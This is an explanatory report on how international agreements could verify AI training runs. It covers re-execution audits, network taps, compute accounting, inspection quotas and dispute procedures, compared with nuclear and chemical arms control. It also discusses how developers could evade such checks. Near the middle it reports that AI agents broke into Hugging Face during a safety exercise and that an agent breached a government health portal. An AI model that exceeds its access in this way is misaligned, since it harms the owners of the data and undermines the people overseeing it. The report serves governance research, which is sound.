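|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | A design; Nvidia has used similar control software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some chips | A working version, and a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other work |
| Partial re-execution of training | Published methods, and published forgeries that defeat them | A test that a well-funded developer cannot fool |
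| Exact replay | Software that reproduces the arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights as it generates text | Greater speed, and a demonstration on large training runs |
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that record traffic for the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse | A version that resists attack by either government |
| The gateway with split fibres | A software simulation | Hardware, and tests by hostile experts |
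| Taps on internal training cables | Early engineering studies | Evidence that splitters work at those speeds in real conditions |

The simulated gateway handled about 39 million bits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries up to 100 billion, about 2,500 times as many. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic at that speed, but they used a programmable commercial switch, which a rival government would be unlikely to trust.

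Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, would avoid the isolated computer system. The developer proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. This may be fast enough for a small random sample of chatbot answers. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing an AI chip's rounding inside one remains unsolved.

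The evidence is weakest for training itself, because the exact replay software, the estimate of hidden messages and the zero-knowledge proof all concern models answering requests. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade both the chip-based and the cable-based methods until much more research is done, and they call for pilot projects and for experts to try to break the systems. The gateway would be a fairly easy place to start, since Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

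## Quotas, access and dispute rules for AI training runs

A working re-execution system would still need rules on how many records the verifier may open, what it may see and what happens when a rerun does not match. Negotiators of earlier regimes settled these points in different ways:

| Regime | Who picks the place | Quota | Notice | Who can block a visit | How the host protects secrets | Who handles disputes |
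|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces treaty | Inspecting state | 10–20% of declared units in each period | Short | Nobody at declared sites; the host for challenge inspections | Covers equipment, closes narrow doorways | Member states, by negotiation |
| IAEA routine inspections | The agency, among agreed points | Cap on inspector-days | 24 hours to a week; some visits unannounced | Nobody, but the state can object to individual inspectors | Keeps inspectors to the agreed points | IAEA board, then the UN Security Council |
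| IAEA Additional Protocol | The agency | None | 24 hours; two hours or less during a visit | Nobody, but away from nuclear sites the state may offer other means | Managed access | IAEA board, then the UN Security Council |
| New START | Inspecting state, among declared sites | 18 a year | 32 hours, without naming the site | The host, by claiming a temporary exemption | Covers warheads but leaves them countable | A two-country commission, by agreement only |
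| Chemical Weapons Convention, "other" chemical plants | Weighted random draw | Three plus 5% of declared sites, up to 20 a year | 120 hours | Nobody | Can withhold records and keep samples on site | Executive Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Accusing state | None | 12 hours before the team arrives; access up to 108 hours after | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | Managed access | Executive Council |

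New START's inspection sequence carries over most directly to AI training runs. The host gave a warhead count for each missile before it learned which one the inspectors would open. A developer can similarly hand over hashes of its training transcript before the verifier selects segments to check. The developer may still fear that the verifier will target segments containing valuable secrets. To prevent this, each side could commit to a secret number before both reveal them, and the combined numbers would determine which segments the verifier reruns.

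### How many segments to rerun

A developer might record a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as 10,000 segments of 10²² FLOP each. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, rerunning 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would mean rerunning 9,500 of the 10,000 segments.

The 300 reruns take 3 per cent of the original computation, which would still occupy a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, for about 87 days. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed. If the developer divided the same run into 100,000 segments and 1 per cent were false, 300 reruns would give the same 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment in about nine days.

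The developer would then have to keep ten times as many checkpoints. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes, storage for a one-terabyte model would rise from about $450,000 to $4.5 million. The actual cost would be higher, because restarting a run requires more than the weights. Shorter segments also help a forger who needs only one false segment, since the chance of finding it falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

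A treaty could set the number of reruns in at least three ways. The simplest is a fixed number, such as 300 for every run. Its cost is predictable, but it gives less protection as runs grow. Suppose that the verifier worries about 10²⁴ FLOP of falsified training, whatever the size of the run, and that segments stay at 10²² FLOP:

| Rule | Chance of detection, run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of detection, run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Computing for the audit |
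|---|---|---|---|
| 300 reruns for each run | 95% | 26% | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases |
| 3% of all segments | 95% | 95% | 3 × 10²⁴, then 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The dilution is worse if the treaty fixes the number of runs the verifier may audit. With 20 audits a year and 40 declared runs, a run with 1 per cent false segments has about a 48 per cent chance of being discovered, but this falls to 5 per cent if 400 runs are declared. New START showed the reverse effect, since it had a smaller quota but also a shorter list of sites.

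If the number of checks is proportional to declared compute, it rises with the size of the run, and a developer gains little by padding its declaration with small runs. But a developer that reports a run at half its real size also halves the number of checks, which was the weakness of the conventional forces treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by calculating the quota from the number of chips in the data centre and the hours they ran, which power meters can help to confirm. They would also need to set a minimum number of checks for each run. Three per cent of a 100-segment run is three segments, and if a tenth of the segments were false, rerunning three would miss all the false ones 73 per cent of the time.

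With continuous automated sampling, the verifier draws segments while the run is still going. If the run lasts 100 days and produces 100 segments a day, the verifier could rerun three of each day's segments after the developer has handed over the hashes. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could just keep up. If 1 per cent of the segments are false throughout the run, the verifier has an even chance of finding one by day 23 and a 95 per cent chance by the end. An audit that started after the run would need the same amount of computing to reach 95 per cent, but would get there almost three months after the developer had a finished model to copy.

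Continuous sampling has drawbacks beyond the compute it uses. It requires permanent equipment in the developer's building, which gives both sides more time to attack it, and it regularly produces false alarms. It still looks like the best basis for checking declared runs, because only early detection leaves governments time to act. The sampling rate should bind both the verifier and the developer, so that neither can negotiate it away in a year without incidents.

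The verifier could also reserve some reruns for segments that look odd, for instance because the weights change unusually fast. Choosing segments at random for 250 of the 300 reruns still gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting 1 per cent falsification. The other 50 give the verifier its best chance of catching a single false segment. Visits by human inspectors need a separate quota, so that pursuing a suspicion does not use up routine checks, as it did under the conventional forces treaty.

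### What the verifier may see

Some of the rules for physical inspection in older treaties would work in a data centre. Inspectors could count racks and trace cables while the operator covered labels and screens, and they could choose a few server rooms at random. They would need visits like these to confirm that every cable leaving the cluster has a tap on it.

Perimeter rules are less useful. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention log and search vehicles leaving a site but may not search people, and a one-terabyte model fits on a drive in a coat pocket. Letting the developer cover sensitive items doesn't help inspectors check a training run either, because the evidence they need is the code, data and weights, which are the secrets the developer most wants to keep. Inspectors can't examine that evidence without seeing the secrets.

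An audit environment, like the isolated system in Cankaya's design, avoids this choice by running the test inside the prover's own facility, where the data is kept. The verifier's audit request enters through a one-way optical link, whose receiving end has no laser and so cannot send anything back. Each side has its own small, simple computer in the environment, which uses ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation and then compares the result with the record. Only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the environment.

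The prover controls and monitors everything that leaves the verifier's computer, so it does not have to trust that computer, but it must trust its own equipment to strip hidden signals from the answer. The verifier has a harder problem because its computer sits in a rival's building. It needs cameras, seals and probably guards from both sides to be confident that nobody has opened the machine. It must also trust that the taps recorded all the traffic, because otherwise the check will run on an incomplete record.

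Both sides rely on the optical parts and on their computers not sharing a flaw, so the computers should come from different suppliers and run different code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Using separate computers reduces how much the two sides must jointly trust, but they still have to agree on the security of the room. The paper also says that more physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, so inspectors might begin with closer supervision and end it as the equipment improves.

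Baker and colleagues would also keep each answer small, starting with a bare yes or no on compliance. Three hundred such answers carry at most 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. They warn that answers of a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little training data. Even a yes or no can be sensitive if the verifier chooses the question, for example whether the training data included a particular military file. Both sides should therefore approve every test in advance. They also need a limit on equipment failures, because a verifier could make its device fail on purpose to send a signal.

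Keeping the records is risky when the training data include medical files or intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could choose from the hashes early, without seeing the data they represent, and the prover could then store only the data behind the chosen hashes. But the verifier could not return years later to test different segments.

### When a segment does not match

Suppose a verifier audits 50 honest runs in a year and reruns 300 segments of each. If one in 10,000 honest segments fails to match, the 15,000 comparisons will produce an average of 1.5 false mismatches, and the chance of at least one is 78 per cent. An agreement that treated every mismatch as a breach would probably lead to a false accusation in its first year.

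Two mismatches in the same run are much stronger evidence than one. An honest run has a 0.04 per cent chance of producing two, so one of the 50 runs would be falsely suspected in about 2 per cent of years. A run with 1 per cent false segments would produce at least two mismatches 80 per cent of the time. The verifier can therefore follow up single mismatches quietly and reserve formal complaints for repeated mismatches in the same run.

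These figures assume that errors are independent and that the error rate is known. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same audits would produce 15 false mismatches, and almost two honest runs a year would have at least two false mismatches each. Nobody has measured the rate for reruns of large training runs, so an agreement would need a trial period in which mismatches carried no penalty. Otherwise a developer could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, or a verifier could do the reverse.

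After that, a dispute could move up through five steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can settle | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Both sides rerun the segment and its neighbours | Whether a passing fault spoiled the first rerun | The IAEA has a nuclear plant's inventory taken again |
| Swap hardware | They repeat it on chips from another source | Whether one machine is faulty or rigged | New START hosts could examine inspectors' equipment, and challenge approved models they thought someone had altered |
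| Disclose more | The developer shows fault logs, and the audit environment releases the size and place of the mismatch | Whether the error arose in the original run | Hosts can lift part of a cover under the Chemical Weapons Convention; New START hosts had to photograph disputed objects on request |
| Joint technical panel | Experts from both sides meet in private | Whether the explanation is plausible, and whether the test needs changing | New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission |
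| Political body | Governments decide whether there was a breach and how to respond | What the consequences will be | The IAEA board and the UN Security Council |

Swapping hardware has the loosest precedent, because a New START inspector's tape measure was much easier to check than an AI chip. The first two steps also can't resolve a mismatch caused by a stray electrical fault that changed a number during the original training, because the mismatch will recur on every machine. Repeating the check can rule out the verifier's equipment as the cause, but clearing the developer requires more disclosure.

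Disclosure should start small. Under the rules for challenge inspections on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors are to begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. For AI, Baker and colleagues would first let more of the developer's own staff examine the records, and let the verifier read the code only as a later step.

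The panel would have a standing role, as the commission did under New START. A US government outline of that treaty's protocol lists the commission's rules as one of ten parts, alongside those for inspections and notifications. Baker and colleagues quote the arms-control scholar Allan Krass, who argued in 1985 that such a body should consist of highly qualified experts and exist to preserve the agreement. But New START's commission could make decisions only if both countries agreed, and when Russia postponed a meeting, no other body could take up the dispute. An AI panel would need a deadline after which unresolved cases moved automatically to the political body.

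Without deadlines, a dishonest developer could finish its run while the experts talked. Baker and colleagues mention a precautionary pause, in which the developer switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The run in the example would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At the rental price they assume, $2 an hour per chip, pausing all of them would cost about $1.4 million a day. That is too much for a single mismatch but reasonable after a second one that the developer cannot explain. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a developer cannot build up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous incidents.

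### Inspections without an accuser

These steps begin with a declared record. An undeclared run has no such record to check, so someone has to decide when other evidence justifies an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request such an inspection, and none has ever done so.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes that an anomaly in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. It argues that governments do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. A new international organisation would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with reports that operators submit voluntarily. The proposal came out of a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

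The chemical weapons record supports them. No government would have to risk retaliation, reveal its intelligence or be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing. Continuous monitoring by an international body also has precedent. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

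One objection to automatic triggers is that they would cause needless inspections. If the organisation checks 1,000 data centres every day and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will carry out about 37 needless inspections a year. Power use can jump for innocent reasons, such as a new cooling system or a popular product. Making the trigger less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but states would know the threshold because they had negotiated it, and a cheater could keep its power use just below it. Some of the data would also come from the state under suspicion, and a rival might feed in false data to get inspectors into a competitor's building.

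An automatic trigger also removes only the first obstacle to an inspection. Syria delayed inspectors who already had a mandate, and Russia later protected Syria in the Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that AI changes on a cycle of six to 24 months, so the organisation would have to keep revising its procedures, and that it would have to recruit inspectors who could earn several times as much in industry.

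*Trust but Quantify*, a paper by Wan, Miars and colleagues from the same event, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 and reached the partly similar conclusion that deep access and automatic triggers matter most. This is weak support, because they designed the score to give both features extra weight. The score also covers only the rules as written. New START received the second-highest score, 56.84, even though its inspections stopped in 2020. Wan and colleagues doubt that states will grant deep access to AI systems and training data, and without it an automatic inspection might show inspectors only locked racks.

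A milder version has a better precedent. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the agency can ask about an inconsistency in the data and then request access, without any government making an accusation. In an AI agreement, an anomaly could automatically trigger a request for an explanation. If the state did not answer satisfactorily within a few days, an inspection would follow unless three-quarters of a council voted to stop it. Most false alarms would then end with a written explanation, for example about a cooling system, and a powerful ally could not block an inspection alone.

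### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts many of these choices into treaty language. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that need further study.

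The draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites and sets no quota for routine checks. Monitoring methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared workloads. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras as a precedent for continuous monitoring. If the treaty's technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

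Because the ceiling is so low, re-execution would take little compute. On 1,000 H100s, rerunning 3 per cent of the largest permitted run would take less than a day, and rerunning all of it would take about 29 days.

Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its code and data, which is much more than an audit environment allows. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and facilities important to national security could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

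Any member may request a challenge inspection, but it goes ahead only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority opposes it.

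Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search both vehicles and people leaving it, whereas the chemical weapons rules exempt people from exit searches. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

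In a dispute, the accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" by other members. These decisions also require consensus.

Even this timetable may be too slow. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. The explanation and the 24 hours before access could take up six of those days, not counting the council's deliberations.

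If the council deadlocks, each of the two powers is left to decide and act on its own. The draft gives both of them everything the technical body learns so that they can reach their own conclusions, and it recognises that members may have to take "drastic actions" to stop a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling first, but a government that expects a veto has little reason to do so.

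Borrowing the chemical weapons rule would create another problem. If one of the two powers accused the other, neither could vote, so a council of two could never block the inspection. The annual limit of 20 inspections would then be the host's main protection against abuse. The Soviet Union rejected a similar arrangement in 1963, when the United States was asking for seven inspections a year.

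## Where the analogy with AI training breaks down

The AI proposals borrow methods that inspectors developed for weapons and nuclear material. Baker argued in 2023 that these methods could work for AI, at least for rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips. Baker expected that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if a nuclear inspection system faced one at least as serious, governments adopted the system anyway, and it worked.

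Nearly every state tells the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles, so there is precedent for disclosing sensitive sites, even though governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are. New START inspectors stood within metres of covered warheads, so there is also precedent for letting inspectors work close to secrets, which AI developers might object to. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in large data centres would cost less than nuclear inspections or about the same. A lack of precedent need not rule out AI inspections either, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research and experimental reactors, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

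The argument depends on two preparations that Baker calls "tall orders", and neither is complete for AI. Engineers must develop a private, secure and affordable way to check what chips have done. Governments must set up an initial, incomplete inspection system with powers that they can expand later. The IAEA could adopt some improvements in the 1990s by majority vote, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

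Baker also listed differences between the two fields, including that the destructive power of nuclear weapons had already been demonstrated, while some of the dangers of AI were speculative. That difference has narrowed. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents were far less harmful than the bombing of Hiroshima, but they give governments a reason to want warning of what others are building. Other differences come from the technology itself, so more political attention will not remove them.

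### Evidence that nobody can collect later

An inspector who arrives a month late can still count the warheads on a missile if no one has removed them, but a finished computation leaves only the records that someone kept. A chip used to train a banned model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather. IAEA inspectors could tell from a few particles that North Korea had separated plutonium in three different years, but Baker finds no obvious counterpart in AI to this kind of environmental sampling.

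Snapshots and network taps would create a lasting record while a training run is under way. Cloud companies already log chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these logs as usable now. A company that falsified its logs would also have to keep them consistent with its invoices. But the logs do not cover developers that own their chips, and no single company's logs show what a customer rents from other companies.

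No method can check training done before the monitoring equipment was installed. When a state joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA can measure the plutonium it declares, whatever year the state produced it. A verifier of AI training has no comparable way to check an initial list of trained models. The computing that produced them left no trusted record, and an omitted model might be a single file on a drive. An agreement would have to accept the initial list largely on trust and apply its checks to new runs.

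### Balancing chip-hours

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's books against the material that remains, but a data centre has no stock of computing to check. Unused chip time can't be stored, and nothing on a chip shows whether it was idle or busy in a given hour. The verifier can only compare the hours the chips could have run with the hours the declared runs needed.

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe three ways to do it. The simplest uses the formula

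chip-hours explained = declared operations / (chip's top speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the chips and the software. Suppose that a data centre has 30,000 H100s, runs them for 100 days and declares one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips had 72 million hours available. How many of those hours the run explains depends on the utilisation that the verifier assumes:

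| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Hidden training that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.4 million | 2.6 million (4%) | 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 55.6 million | 16.4 million (23%) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60% | 46.3 million | 25.7 million (36%) | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the developer really achieved 40 per cent, almost all of its computing is accounted for. But a verifier who suspects that it secretly achieved 50 per cent has to use the second row, where almost a quarter of an honest developer's computing appears unaccounted for. By comparison, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

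The second method estimates how many operations the chips physically performed from the electricity they used. This count can include repeated calculations, because chips often save memory during training by recalculating results instead of storing them. If the agreement lets developers claim four physical operations for every three useful ones, a developer that needs no repetition can hide 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind a declared run of 10²⁶. The developer could also pad its code with pointless instructions, which the verifier would have to find by examining the code. The conversion from electricity to operations is uncertain too, because it varies with the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the weather. Meta saw the speed of one training run vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

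The third method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. It could support the first method, since a developer that had found a more efficient way to train might also change the pattern. A cheater might be able to finish the declared work in fewer hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is possible.

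These errors would be too large if the verifier had to find the computing equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium in a stock of 800 kg. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show only that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. If the legal limit is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the data centre in the example could leave 23 per cent of its hours unexplained all year, and those hours would provide only about a fifth of the computing needed for a forbidden run. Five such data centres could together hide a whole run, so the verifier would also need evidence that their chips could not work together, such as evidence of limits on the connections between sites.

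Although nobody can store unused chip-hours, a developer could train for a few spare hours each night, save the weights and continue the next night, much as a state might remove a little plutonium in each accounting period. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours over many months.

Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium can get stuck in pipes. Baker and colleagues also find chips the most practical input to AI development to account for, because advanced AI chips are specialised and are bulky in the numbers that large runs require. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses.

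### Copied models and moving thresholds

Even if inspectors make a developer delete a forbidden model, they cannot show that every copy is gone.

The copies still need chips to run on. Baker and colleagues would verify large-scale use of models as well as training, so a developer could not easily offer a forbidden model to millions of people from a declared data centre. Small-scale use is harder to prevent. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let groups of up to 16 of these chips go undeclared. Such a group could run a copied model for a few users, who might want it for cyberattacks.

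The verifier therefore needs to find a forbidden run before it ends. A large run lasting 100 days leaves much more time for this than the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA allows for plutonium metal. The political response is likely to take longer than detection. The IAEA's board took 51 days to act on North Korea's refusal, by which time a 100-day training run would be about half finished.

A limit on computing also becomes outdated faster than a limit on plutonium, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year. If the computing requirement halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and train a model that would originally have taken 4 × 10²⁷. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without any new training, by computing for longer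 before they answer.

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, which would require more chip checks, but they will also face pressure to raise it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Daley accepts that computing can only temporarily stand in for ability and would use it only as a warning sign. On that view, an out-of-date threshold makes the warning less useful, but two governments could still learn about each other's largest projects.

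Inspectors would find it much harder to check a treaty that limited AI abilities directly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the SS-20, a missile banned by the INF Treaty that looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test shows what harm an AI model could do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, whereas judging an AI system's abilities takes an inspector as capable as the system. This is a serious objection to a treaty on abilities, but a much weaker one to re-execution, because comparing two sets of weights requires no judgement about what the model can do.

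### Undeclared data centres

Sampling declared runs cannot reveal a data centre that nobody declared, and nuclear inspectors have rarely found secret sites by themselves. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers granted after the 1991 war. Baker reports that the negotiators of the early 1970s are usually said to have left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to notice secret plants and thought most countries could not build everything a weapons programme needed, although the evidence for these explanations is thin. Iraq proved the first assumption wrong, and the second became less true as technology spread. An AI agreement could repeat both mistakes if it relied on intelligence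 agencies to find hidden data centres and on the difficulty of making advanced chips.

For now, only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while many countries have uranium, so Baker considers the supply of chips more concentrated than that of nuclear material. A large data centre is hard to conceal. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one year takes about 40,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. If each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 60 megawatts. Infrared cameras can detect the heat, but they cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

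Smaller runs are much harder to detect from a distance. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year needs only about 80 H100s and 120 kilowatts, which an office building could supply. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 150 kilowatts on average. Remote sensing can therefore support a limit on the largest runs, but it would not help much with the low ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

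The alternative is to track the chips from the factory onwards. If the world has 20 million of them, 40,000 is one in 500, so a register that was 99.8 per cent complete could still miss enough chips for the forbidden run. Present controls are not designed for that accuracy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Ansari points out that the restrictions alone do not show who uses a chip after its sale or whether a buyer has passed it on through a third country. Smuggled chips would still have to be gathered in one place, or in several places with fast connections, which gives intelligence agencies another chance to notice them.

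Built-in meters could report what a chip does, but the technology is not ready. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Chip production may have spread to more companies and countries by then, which would make it harder to require meters everywhere.

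People may be a better source of evidence in the meantime. Baker and colleagues list people who would know about a hidden data centre, including builders, guards, chip suppliers, maintenance crews and accountants. Fewer people would need to know about a false record in a declared data centre. Defeating the monitoring equipment would also take rare skills. Baker and colleagues interviewed one academic who estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security. A verifier might therefore be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer them a safe way to report a violation. They might not use it, especially in a country that could punish their families.

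### Which IAEA tools have an AI counterpart

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments | High | Needs no government's or developer's consent |
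| Voluntary reports by states | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Depends on developers' goodwill |
| List of all nuclear material at a plant | List of all chips and other hardware at a data centre | Low | No organisation has the power to demand it |

Many of the IAEA's other tools, including environmental sampling, depend on measuring nuclear material, and these are the hardest to transfer.

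Krawec's ratings measure how soon someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. The hardware list has the lowest rating, yet chip sampling and compute accounting both depend on such a list. The obstacle is political, since data-centre operators know what hardware they have installed. The public database could begin at once, but on its own it would mainly show what companies and governments had allowed others to see. The IAEA updates its version twice a day and uses it to check other evidence.

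### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs to see enough of a rival's activity to know whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if one side can safely give enough access to satisfy the other.

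The gap between those two amounts depends on the technology. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, so satellites can count them without exposing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Like silos, AI data centres are large and visible from outside, but one cluster of chips, like a fermenter, may do commercial, scientific and military work.

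Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. It should help by letting the verifier learn more from less access, but the same analysis also extracts more secrets. Regular compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn by analyzing stored reports with the AI systems available in ten years.

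Suppose a verifier needs 40 reports a month to be confident and the host can safely provide 60. Better analysis might mean that the verifier needs only 30. But if it also means that the host considers only 25 safe, the two sides can no longer agree, even though the monitoring has improved. Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. When the host restricts access, opponents of the agreement in the other country can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections, which increases the host's fear of spying.

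The numbers in this example are invented, and Daley offers no measurements showing that the host's limit would fall faster than the verifier's needs. Satellites are a counterexample from nuclear arms control, since they improved monitoring and the parties agreed not to interfere with them. But satellites could count silos without the host's records, which AI verification depends on, so Daley's concern applies more strongly to AI.

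Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the equipment so that it releases only the answer about compliance and the host can confirm this. The audit environment attempts this by giving yes-or-no answers. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, according to Daley, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole inspection system against a hostile government. Daley therefore wants experts from both sides to test equipment together before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

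### Unequal rivals and private companies

Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. New START gave the United States and Russia the same limits. Daley sees no such basis in AI if a lead could become permanent, because the leader would gain little from showing its rival what it is doing. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel, in remarks quoted by VOA, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have a reason to keep racing.

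Not every inspection system requires parity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly exempts its five nuclear-armed members from inspections that most members accept. But the members that accept inspections had given up competing for nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor China has given up competing in AI. Daley thinks a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. It would also have to be modest, with each side warning the other about large runs and both free to continue.

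Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz warn that companies may give too little weight to national interests. The IAEA already inspects private nuclear plants and the OPCW inspects chemical factories, but an AI agreement would depend more heavily on companies. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers to carry out much of the work, each with its own secrets to protect. A government could sign in good faith and still make an inaccurate declaration if one of its companies misled it.

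The companies also employ most of the people who would make good inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years.

Governments could afford to close this gap. Paying 200 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than the $139 million needed to rent 29,000 H100s for one 100-day run at $2 an hour each. Most inspectors would only count chips and check seals, which does not require such rare skills. A smaller group of experts would have to design the tests and judge disputed results, and governments would have to accept paying them far more than other international officials.

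### The US-China talks

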